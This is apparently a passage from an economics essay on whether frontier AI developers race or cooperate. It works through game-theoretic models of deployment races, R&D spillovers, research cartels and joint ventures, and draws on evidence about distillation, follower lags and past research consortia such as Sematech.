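The developers in Gan's model respond to the danger, but too weakly. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers may not respond at all. Suppose either of two developers could deploy AGI now, at a cost of 100. It has a 60% chance of working, in which case the first to deploy gets 1,000. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each of them 2,000.

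| | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | 600 | 0 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | −800 | −800 |
| Cost of deploying | −100 | 0 |
| Total | −300 | −800 |

Deploying first loses 300 on average, but that is still 500 better than letting the rival do it. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 4,000, the averages would be −1,100 and −1,600, and the difference would still be 500, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whoever deploys first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which developers deploy even though they expect a loss. Here it runs from 167 to 1,500. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 2,833.

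Sharing the prize shrinks the region, because the follower then has a reason to wait. In this example, the follower would have to receive about 47% of the prize for the developers to wait as long as they would if they decided jointly.

The result depends on the right-hand column. Tan assumes that if one developer holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than −300, and a bigger catastrophe would be a stronger reason to wait. Tan accepts this logic for nuclear weapons, where waiting keeps both sides alive. Tan also notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, found that restraint can be stable if both sides choose before the race begins and the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

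Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety improves at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, two cutoffs decide what happens:

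- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing flat out regardless of the rival no longer makes sense, because the leader does better to wait for safety to catch up, at least for a while.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A larger danger deters these firms because the leader's pause lowers the risk, whereas in Tan's model a pause only changes who causes the disaster.

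When the risk of catastrophe is below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if both race than if both keep to a safe pace, so their own interests wouldn't lead them to slow down even if they chose jointly. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to slow them down could still be intolerable to everyone else.

Competition can even make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately first. When the risk is fairly low, the advantage of being first makes them release too early. At higher risks, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from the result, so fewer systems come out than the firms would choose jointly. At very high risks, neither firm releases its system straight away, with or without an agreement. The early-release problem gets worse when the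 firms' technologies are alike, as those of frontier developers tend to be. But the model assumes that a firm can stop a catastrophe by withdrawing a system that proves unsafe, which rules out the worst cases that Tan has in mind.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race unless it led to new liability or a sharing of the prize. The Hugging Face incident is a small test of this prediction. It led to OpenAI's pause and was one of Amodei's reasons for calling for pacing, but no developer promised to slow down in response to his call.

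### Whether to race at all

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the idea that a rival is bound to race. They write mainly about countries, but much of the argument applies to companies. The case for racing, as they reconstruct it, is that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal who controls it, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. They score the outcomes for one side and revise the scores as they go.

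| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that better alignment wouldn't remove, such as deliberate misuse or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. A race also makes much safety research less useful, since discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. The second revision reflects doubts about the prize. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, and if AI improves itself so fast that people lose control, no human wins. The last revision adds what the two sides could gain from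 joint safety research and verified limits.

In the top row, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, but should still race if the other is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a side should do when its rival is certain to race, because they think that case is unrealistic.

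If the numbers in the bottom row are taken literally, holding back is the better choice when the other side is more than one-third likely to do the same. But the numbers are meant only as a ranking. Replacing the 5 with 3.5 keeps the ranking and raises that threshold to two-thirds. For someone who thinks the chance is about half, the better choice therefore depends on which numbers are used.

They argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many models openly. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed more than $1.6 trillion to computing power, so the claim is hard to defend for companies. Their warning that talk of a race can start one still applies to governments. For example, when the US Treasury declares that the Chinese won't pause, it gives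 Chinese officials a reason to continue.

Supporters of racing reply that holding back is naive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful". Some also argue that safety researchers learn most from the strongest models, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too. If so, Gan's assumption that safety knowledge grows steadily each month overstates the benefit of delay.

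A more appealing argument is that the most careful developer should deploy first so that a careless one doesn't. Tan calls the extra incentive this creates a "saviour premium". Suppose that in the earlier example a developer puts its own chance of success at 60% but its rival's at only 50%. Deploying first is still worth −300, but letting the rival do it is now worth −1,000, so the advantage of going first rises from 500 to 700. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 4,000, the advantage would be 900, so fear of a worse catastrophe gives this developer more reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk, although they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

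Even if a developer is right that its rivals are less careful, winning the race reduces the risk only if its system replaces theirs. Suppose the careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one's has 30%. If the first system to arrive prevents the second from ever running, the careful developer cuts the risk from 30% to 10% by winning. If both systems run and the risks are independent, the careful developer's system raises the total risk from 30% to 37%. The lead has changed hands in 2026 in a way that fits the second case better. A careful developer could still help in that case by persuading its rivals to adopt its safety methods, but it would have to bring the careless system's risk down to about 22% just to offset the risk from its own system.

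## Using spillovers to predict whether cooperation slows research

In the two-firm race, a cartel slowed research when the winner took most of the prize and sped it up once the loser's share passed about 45%. The loser gets a share partly because rivals learn from each other's research without paying for it. In the model in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (D'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988), firms that set their research budgets together do more research than competing firms if more than half of the benefit leaks to rivals, and less if the leakage is below half. Most later work on research cooperation starts from this result.

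### Two firms that learn from each other

Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do to lower its cost per unit. Each then sees both firms' costs and chooses how much to produce. The spillover rate, s, is the share of each cost saving that also reaches the rival.

The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any real industry. The price is 200 minus the firms' combined output. A unit costs 100 to make before any research, and x units of research cost x². If firm 1 does x₁ units of research and firm 2 does x₂, their unit costs are

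c₁ = 100 − x₁ − s·x₂

c₂ = 100 − x₂ − s·x₁

It is easiest to solve the output stage first. Firm 1 earns (200 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)q₁ from producing q₁ units. Taking q₂ as given, it does best at q₁ = (200 − q₂ − c₁)/2. Firm 2 follows the same rule, and solving the two together gives

q₁ = (200 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

At that output, firm 1 earns q₁² before paying for its research. Its own cost affects its output twice as much as its rival's cost does. Putting in the two costs gives

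q₁ = (100 + (2 − s)x₁ + (2s − 1)x₂)/3

The last term shows how firm 2's research affects firm 1. A unit of that research lowers firm 2's cost by 1, so firm 2 produces more, the price falls, and firm 1's output drops by 1/3. The same unit also lowers firm 1's cost by s, which raises firm 1's output by 2s/3. The two effects cancel when s is one half, so a firm's research hurts its rival when s is lower than that and helps it when s is higher.

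A competing firm ignores this effect on its rival. It adds research until the gain to itself equals the cost of a little more, which happens at

(2/3)(2 − s)q = 2x

A research cartel counts the effect on both members, so it adds (2/3)(2s − 1)q to the left-hand side:

(2/3)(1 + s)q = 2x

If both firms do the same amount of research, each produces q = (100 + (1 + s)x)/3. Substituting this into the two conditions gives

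Competition: x = 100(2 − s) / (9 − (2 − s)(1 + s))

Cartel: x = 100(1 + s) / (9 − (1 + s)²)

At s = 0.1, these come to 190/6.91 = 27.5 for competitors and 110/7.79 = 14.1 for a cartel. At s = 0.8, they come to 120/6.84 = 17.5 for competitors and 180/5.76 = 31.3 for a cartel.

| Spillover rate | Who sets the budgets | Research by each firm | Unit cost afterwards | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
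| 0.1 | Each firm | 27.5 | 69.8 | 113.2 | 1,129 |
| 0.1 | Cartel | 14.1 | 84.5 | 123.0 | 1,284 |
| 0.5 | Either | 22.2 | 66.7 | 111.1 | 1,481 |
| 0.8 | Each firm | 17.5 | 68.4 | 112.3 | 1,616 |
| 0.8 | Cartel | 31.3 | 43.8 | 95.8 | 1,736 |

The cartel raises its members' profits at spillover rates of both 0.1 and 0.8. At 0.1, when little research leaks to other firms, the members save money by halving their research, and customers pay about 9% more. The members nearly double their research at 0.8, when most of it leaks, and customers pay 15% less. Each member is tempted to do more research than it promised at 0.1 and less at 0.8.

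The same derivation works for other numbers. If the demand intercept is a, the initial unit cost is A, the slope of demand is b and the cost of research is γx²/2, then a − A replaces the 100 and 4.5bγ replaces the 9. The dividing line stays at one half. In an erratum to the same paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking of firms that collude on price as well as research, but the correction doesn't affect the comparison here.

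D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also calculated how much research would be best for firms and customers together. At s = 0.1, it is 39.4 in this illustration, well above what either the competitors or the cartel would do. This shortfall is economists' usual objection to a research cartel when little research leaks between firms.

### When firms would rather do no research

A pause goes further than a research cartel because members agree to do none of the restricted research. In *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels*, Amir, Garcia and colleagues (2011) used the same model to study when competing firms would prefer to do no research. In the illustration, if nothing spills over, each competitor does 28.6 units of research and makes a profit of 1,020. Each would make 1,111 if neither did any research. They do it anyway because a firm that stopped alone would fall behind.

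In the illustration, s must be below about 0.08 for firms to prefer stopping all research over competing. Amir and colleagues found that firms never prefer stopping when s is above 0.2, whatever the cost of research. They also found that a no-research agreement always harms customers. But even when nothing leaks, the most profitable agreement includes some research, so frontier developers that cared only about profit would probably slow down rather than stop. The developers' stated positions in 2026 are consistent with this, although there are many other reasons to oppose a halt.

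### Charging both firms for the danger

A simple way to add the shared risk of catastrophe is to charge each firm h for every unit of research that either of them does. This is an extension of the illustration, and doesn't come from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. Firm 1's profit becomes

q₁² − x₁² − h(x₁ + x₂)

A competing firm counts only the h that its research costs itself, while a cartel counts the cost to both:

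Competition: (2/3)(2 − s)q = 2x + h

Cartel: (2/3)(1 + s)q = 2x + 2h

At s = 0.8, substituting for q gives

Competition: x = (120 − 4.5h)/6.84

Cartel: x = (180 − 9h)/5.76

The cartel and the competitors do the same amount of research when 5.76(120 − 4.5h) = 6.84(180 − 9h), which simplifies to 35.64h = 540, so h is about 15.2. The cartel does less research only if h is higher than that.

| Charge to each firm, h | Research by each competitor | Research by each cartel member |
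|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| 15.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 0 |

The danger also leads competitors to do less research. By the time it is large enough for the cartel to slow research further, they have already cut theirs by more than half. With spillovers of s = 0.6, the cartel starts to slow research when the danger reaches h = 5.6, and with s = 0.9, when it reaches h = 19.0.

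At the turning point for s = 0.8, the last unit of research costs the firm that does it 15.2, and the added danger costs each firm another 15.2. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering another $10 billion of capability research, and 80% of the results would leak to an equally valuable rival. A cartel would start to slow research once that spending added about one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed both companies. At low spillover rates, joint budgets slow research even without any danger.

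The charge rises linearly with research, unlike the hazard in Gan's model, and there is no prize for being first. Such a prize would make a cartel more likely to slow research. The figure of 15.2 is therefore useful mainly for showing how much danger it takes to offset a high spillover rate.

### How prices, product differences and more firms move the threshold

The threshold of one half applies to firms that sell identical products and choose their output. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) derives the threshold for other markets. It measures product similarity with a number θ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones.

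If firms choose quantities, the threshold is θ/2 for any number of firms. When a firm improves, it takes fewer customers from a rival whose product is different, so less leakage is enough for its research to help the rival on balance. If two firms choose prices instead, the threshold is higher, at θ/(2 − θ²), and it rises further as more firms join the market.

| Similarity of products, θ | Firms choose quantities | Two firms choose prices | Five firms choose prices |
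|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008), in *Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition with cooperative R&D*, explain why price competition makes such a difference. When a firm's research lowers its rival's costs, the rival cuts its price and the firm responds by cutting its own. Customers get much of the benefit of the leaked finding, so the firms gain less by doing more research together. When their products are nearly identical, a cartel does more research than competitors only if almost all research findings leak.

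The quantity model fits frontier developers better when chips are scarce, and the price model fits better when they have chips to spare. Developers publish prices and change them often, which looks like price competition, but they also commit to buying chips years ahead, and a developer with no spare chips can't serve many more customers by charging less. The best AI models score close together and can do many of the same jobs, which suggests a fairly high θ. Nobody seems to have measured θ, but if it were 0.8, the threshold would be between about 0.4 and 0.64, depending on how the developers compete.

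### How far followers lag

The easiest evidence to find is how soon followers match the leaders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, and the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The leading US developers are closer together in the 2026 rankings.

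Other measures give very different impressions. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at only 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026). Yet in July, a joint assessment by British and American government institutes found the Chinese model Kimi K3 far behind in hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Followers can evidently catch up much faster in some skills than in others.

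None of these lags is a spillover rate. A company could stay seven months behind the leader by copying everything, or by independently doing the same research with fewer chips. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know how fast the follower would advance if the leader slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want forecasters to ask this instead. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers.

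### Publications, secrets and people who change jobs

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate common knowledge from private technique. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's training compute (the amount of computation used to train it) and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attributed the differences in score that compute couldn't explain to progress shared across the field, to the company or to the individual model.

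Shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient over the period. Company-specific technique explained 14–18% of the differences in performance across all the models. At the frontier, though, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute used for the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

In these figures, growth of 5,000 times is about 12.3 doublings and shared progress adds another 2.9, so roughly 19% of the combined growth came from knowledge that was available to everyone. This isn't quite a spillover rate, because some of the shared knowledge came from universities and private techniques also contributed. But it suggests that rivals had to buy for themselves most of what put a developer at the frontier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, takes a similar view of the contest between countries. Parrack thinks copying could wipe out the US research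 lead of a few months, and sees the country's ninefold advantage in compute as the real one.

The data end in March 2025, and developers may share less now. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes more generally that a frontier company may be able to keep its innovations in algorithms, data and hardware from spreading. Some of these innovations may be useless elsewhere anyway, because they suit only that company's own combination of models, chips and software.

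Secrets also spread when employees change companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) compares companies that hire AI workers from other firms with companies that hire other IT workers. The productivity gain from the previous employer's knowledge is two to three times as large for AI workers, after adjusting for the number of workers. Workers from organisations with few layers of management bring the largest gains, because they tend to have broader skills. The comparison covers firms in general, so it can't show what share of a frontier developer's advances a departing researcher takes to a new employer. But it suggests that leakage between American developers, which hire from the same small group of people, could be higher than one would estimate from their publications.

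### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It lets a rival learn from a finished model without seeing the research behind it, so even the gains that the original developer got from compute can spill over to the rival.

The practice can be simple. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is paying once for an expensive answer and using it repeatedly.

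Some of it is on a much larger scale. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American technology think tank, cites Anthropic's count of at least 44.8 million exchanges that four Chinese companies had with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

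Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of it depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A US official gave Reuters a similar view, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that benchmarks can't separate the two explanations. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

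Access may partly explain why results are uneven across skills. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few companies because of its hacking abilities. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, which would fit Kimi K3's poor results in hacking, though those could have other causes.

Most of this evidence concerns companies that would be outside an agreement among American developers. Members of a research cartel set their budgets to maximize their own combined profits, so a finding that leaks to an outsider gives them no reason to do more research. Setting budgets jointly can speed up research only if findings leak between members. The Chinese evidence still shows that anyone prepared to copy a released model can learn a good deal from it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict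 the use of their outputs to train competing models, and an American rival has more to fear from a lawsuit than a company in China does.

Developers can also change the spillover rate. Urwin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on how to block distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the crackdown on distillation and the restrictions on chips take effect. A wider gap would make a slowdown among American developers less risky, because outsiders would take longer to catch up. But it would also make each new model more profitable for its developer, which would give developers a stronger reason to speed up if they had no agreement.

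### A rough spillover rate for frontier AI

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers the most direct way to turn a lag into a spillover rate. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap with the leader each month. Gan chose the fraction so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgment. On these assumptions, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion.

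That 81% is a share of the follower's progress, so it must be converted to a spillover rate, which is a share of the leader's. At the start, the leader's capability rises by 0.0123 a month on Gan's scale, and diffusion adds 0.0062 a month to the follower's. The spillover rate is therefore almost exactly one half, which is the threshold for identical products when firms choose quantities. The inputs are guesses, so the match may be a coincidence.

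Diffusion also takes time. At Gan's fitted rate, the gap closes by about 10.6% each month. Ignoring the follower's own research, 27% of a single advance by the leader would reach the follower within three months, half within six and a half months, and 72% within a year. The relevant spillover rate depends on how long an advance remains valuable. If a new model earns most of its money in the three to six months before a better one replaces it, the rate is between about 0.27 and 0.47. If an advance stays useful for several years, nearly all of it reaches the follower in that time.

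The lead has sometimes changed within weeks in 2026, so the shorter period seems more realistic for a single model. Techniques can last longer than the models that first used them, which suggests a higher rate. Taking the 19% from Mertens and colleagues' figures as a low estimate, a reasonable range for leakage between frontier developers is 0.2 to 0.5. This range is a judgment based on two indirect sources, one of which concerns the gap between countries.

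Most of that range lies below the thresholds of 0.4 to 0.64 for fairly similar products. Joint budgets would therefore probably slow capability research somewhat, even before the developers considered the danger of a catastrophe. That danger and the race to be first are further reasons to expect joint budgets to slow research. But the range overlaps with the threshold for firms that choose quantities, so an agreement would still need an explicit ceiling.

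The developers could narrow the range by telling an independent evaluator when they discovered their important techniques and how they learned of them. The evaluator could then compare the answers across companies. Developers are duplicating work if they usually reach the same result separately, but the spillover rate is high if one usually learns it from another.

### Safety findings leak differently

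A developer that distils a rival's model can copy answers that teach its own model to write better code, but those answers reveal little about how the rival monitors its models, which safety tests they failed or why it delayed a release. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected general research to leak more than work on a specific application. Much practical safety work is specific to one company's models and systems, so by their reasoning it would tend to stay inside the company unless the company published it.

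Gan builds this difference into the model. The follower gains capability from the leader but has to develop its own safety knowledge, which it does at half the leader's rate. That rate is an assumption, though the House Homeland Security Committee gives the general idea some support. It finds that Chinese models can differ from American ones in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

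Safety research also differs from capability research in that a rival can gain from it even if nothing leaks. A capability finding helps its owner take customers, so the rival loses unless enough of the finding leaks. Suppose that two developers are each worth $300 billion, and one could spend $2 billion on a safety method that lowers the chance of its own models causing a catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would destroy both developers, the method saves each an expected $1.5 billion. The first developer wouldn't pay $2 billion for that alone, but the two would pay it jointly to save $3 billion. Joint decisions therefore raise safety research at any spillover rate, not just above one half, unless safety wins the developer enough customers to outweigh the benefit to its rival.

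If the rival also adopts the method and becomes safer by the same amount, each developer saves an expected $3 billion, so the first one would now pay the $2 billion by itself. Leakage can therefore strengthen the incentive to produce a safety finding, because the inventor is safer when its rival uses it. But a developer may still free-ride by waiting if it expects the other to pay.

When capability leaks without the accompanying safety knowledge, the rival's models also become more dangerous. In the illustration, suppose that each unit of cost saving used by either firm, including any that leaked, adds danger that harms each firm by k. A unit of research then harms each firm by (1 + s)k, which replaces h. At s = 0.8, the cartel slows research when k exceeds 15.2/1.8, or about 8.4. A high spillover rate still gives the cartel a reason to do more capability research, but that reason is weaker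 if what leaks is dangerous to copy.

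## Choosing what to pool: findings, budgets or both

The research cartels in the last section set their budgets together but did not change the spillover rate. Firms that agree to share their findings raise that rate to 1 among themselves, which can change the pace of research more than joint budgets do. In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared firms that pool findings, budgets, both or neither. They found that firms make the most progress when they pool both, in a cartelised joint venture, and the least when they pool only findings, in a competitive joint venture.

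The last section's illustration can be extended to all four. A tenth of each firm's research leaks to the other unless they agree to share. In the two joint ventures, s is 1 in the same formulas:

Competitive joint venture: x = 100/(9 − 2) = 14.3

Cartelised joint venture: x = 200/(9 − 4) = 40

| Arrangement | Research by each firm | Total cut in each firm's unit cost | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
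| Independent research | 27.5 | 30.2 | 1,129 |
| Research cartel | 14.1 | 15.5 | 1,284 |
| Competitive joint venture | 14.3 | 28.6 | 1,633 |
| Cartelised joint venture | 40 | 80 | 2,000 |

A member of the competitive joint venture pays for all of its own research, but each unit of that research lowers its rival's cost as much as its own. The member does about half as much research as an independent firm and relies on the other member for the rest. The cartelised joint venture removes this free riding because its members count the benefit to both firms when they set budgets.

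*Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) turns the comparison into a game for economics students. Pairs of students could invest to lower their costs before selling the same product. When each student benefited fully from the other's investment, they invested significantly more if they could make a binding joint investment decision. Students who cut their investment when deciding alone were typically free riding or reacting to a rival who was.

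### Spillovers on results and spillovers on spending

The table follows d'Aspremont and Jacquemin in assuming that findings add up. If each firm finds 40 units of savings and they share everything, both get 80. Kamien, Muller and Zang instead assumed that spillovers act on spending. Lambertini and Rossini (2004), in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, set out both versions. In the second, if the firms spend y₁ and y₂, firm 1's unit cost falls by

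√(y₁ + s·y₂)

Through spillovers, each dollar the rival spends has the same effect as s dollars of the firm's own spending, so it is subject to the same diminishing returns. This changes the illustration considerably.

| Arrangement, with spillovers on spending | Spending by each firm | Total cut in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 651 | 26.8 |
| Research cartel | 176 | 13.9 |
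| Competitive joint venture | 78 | 12.5 |
| Cartelised joint venture | 408 | 28.6 |

The cartelised joint venture still makes the most progress, but only 7% more than independent firms, and each member spends 37% less. The competitive joint venture now makes the least progress. Economists treat free riding among its members as a defect, but someone who wants slower capability research might welcome it.

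*Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) questions the validity of the version with spillovers on results when spillovers are large. In *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, Amir, Jin and Troege propose testing whether a given research budget achieves more in one laboratory than when split between two that learn from each other through ordinary leaks, as they argue it should. In the illustration, the version with spillovers on results fails this test once s is above about 0.41. With full sharing, two laboratories that spend 1,600 each cut costs by 80, while one laboratory that spends the whole 3,200 cuts them by only 56.6. The figure of 80 is plausible if the two laboratories would pursue different lines of research, but otherwise it is much too high.

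AI research includes both cases. Two developers who use different training techniques may be able to combine their findings. But if they pool their chips for one larger training run, the second developer only contributes more of what the first already had. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the performance of frontier models, so the second table is probably the better guide to a merger of whole laboratories.

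### Merging the frontier developers into one project

Some proposals go beyond capping separate AI developers and would put frontier research in a single project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that governments create one international institution to develop advanced AI and prohibit that work everywhere else. A single project would end the race among its members, but it would also let them share everything, which could speed up capability research.

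Suppose the two firms in the illustration merged their research and promised to keep their combined budget unchanged. Their progress would rise by 82% if findings add up, and by 35% if spillovers act on spending. To hold progress at its old pace, they would have to cut the budget by 70% in the first case and 45% in the second. If half of each firm's findings already leaked to the other, the merger would add less, but they would still need cuts of 44% and 25%. A spending freeze could therefore allow a large acceleration, even though it sounds like restraint.

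The race and the danger of a catastrophe have the opposite effect. In the two-firm patent race, joint decisions cut the speed to about a seventh of what it would be if the firms decided separately. Hinloopen notes that when only the first firm to succeed will profit, the existing firms may agree not to enter the race.

The illustration can include the danger by charging each firm k for every unit of cost saving that either firm uses, as at the end of the last section. If findings add up, the cartelised joint venture moves more slowly than independent firms only when k is above about 7.8, or about 19% of what the saving is worth to a firm on its current output. If spillovers act on spending, a k of about 1, or 2% of that value, is enough. The members of a single project might therefore choose to go slowly for their own sake, but this depends heavily on which assumption about spillovers holds,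 and nobody has tested that for AI. The agreement that creates the project should set the limit on capability directly.

Separate laboratories may struggle to get the same benefits by contract, because each may gain by using its partner's findings and keeping its own secret. In the first table, a member of the competitive joint venture could raise its profit from 1,633 to 2,064 this way. Ferrett and Poyago-Theotoky, in *Horizontal Agreements and R&D Complementarities*, point out that courts may be unable to stop this, because nobody can describe future discoveries precisely enough in advance. They cite the oil companies BP and ARCO, which argued in 2000 that more than twenty years of contracts to pool information at an Alaskan oil field had failed. The US competition authorities approved their merger partly because it would commit them to sharing expertise.

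A merged AI project would also make sharing more reliable, which would make any acceleration from sharing more likely. In Ferrett and Poyago-Theotoky's model, firms outside a merger respond by expanding their output. Developers left out of a single AI project might likewise use its restraint to win customers, which is presumably why the MAGIC proposal would prohibit their work.

### What happened in Sematech and the Japanese consortia

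Fourteen American chipmakers formed the Sematech consortium in 1987 to improve their manufacturing technology. The US government paid just under half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Members had to contribute 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, but could spend whatever they liked in their own laboratories. More than half of Sematech's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for six months to two and a half years.

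*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested two explanations of what such a consortium does. One is that it commits firms to research they would otherwise leave to their rivals, which should raise members' total research spending by at most 1% of sales. The other is that it saves members from repeating one another's work, which should lower their spending. Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each firm's usual spending, its age, its spending the year before and industry conditions that year.

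Membership in Sematech lowered firms' research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. For 1991, this was about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Members' spending rose after Sematech opened, from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, but it rose much more at other firms, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

Sematech could have produced these savings even if its research wasn't very good, because sharing modest results among many firms can save a lot of duplicated work. With 14 equal members and matching government funds, each dollar a firm contributed would pay for $28 of research. By Irwin and Klenow's formula, spending would fall by 1.4% of sales if a dollar of that research were worth just 9 cents of the firm's own.

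In Irwin and Klenow's main estimates, the effect on spending is at least two and a half times its standard error. That is stronger evidence than *SEMATECH Revisited* suggests when it describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Selection is a more serious problem than statistical significance, because the sample included only six of the 14 members and firms chose whether to join. Comparing members with other firms also can't show whether Sematech changed the other firms' spending.

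Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates were too imprecise to show whether members' technology advanced faster or more slowly. They favor the explanation that firms got the same knowledge for less money. So if AI developers' research budgets fell after they formed a consortium, that wouldn't be enough to show that capability research had slowed. An evaluator would have to measure the models' capabilities as well as the spending.

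The Japanese evidence covers many more consortia and suggests the opposite effect on spending. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Part of the gain came from greater spillovers inside the consortia. Both the Japanese consortia and Sematech received government subsidies, so subsidies alone can't explain the difference in spending.

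A later paper by the same economists, Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, may help to explain it. They studied about 145 Japanese consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. They counted the members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared the members with similar firms that hadn't joined. Consortia did better when members worked on similar technologies, and so had more to learn from one another. They did somewhat worse when members competed for the same customers, though this result was less robust. Consortia did best on basic research.

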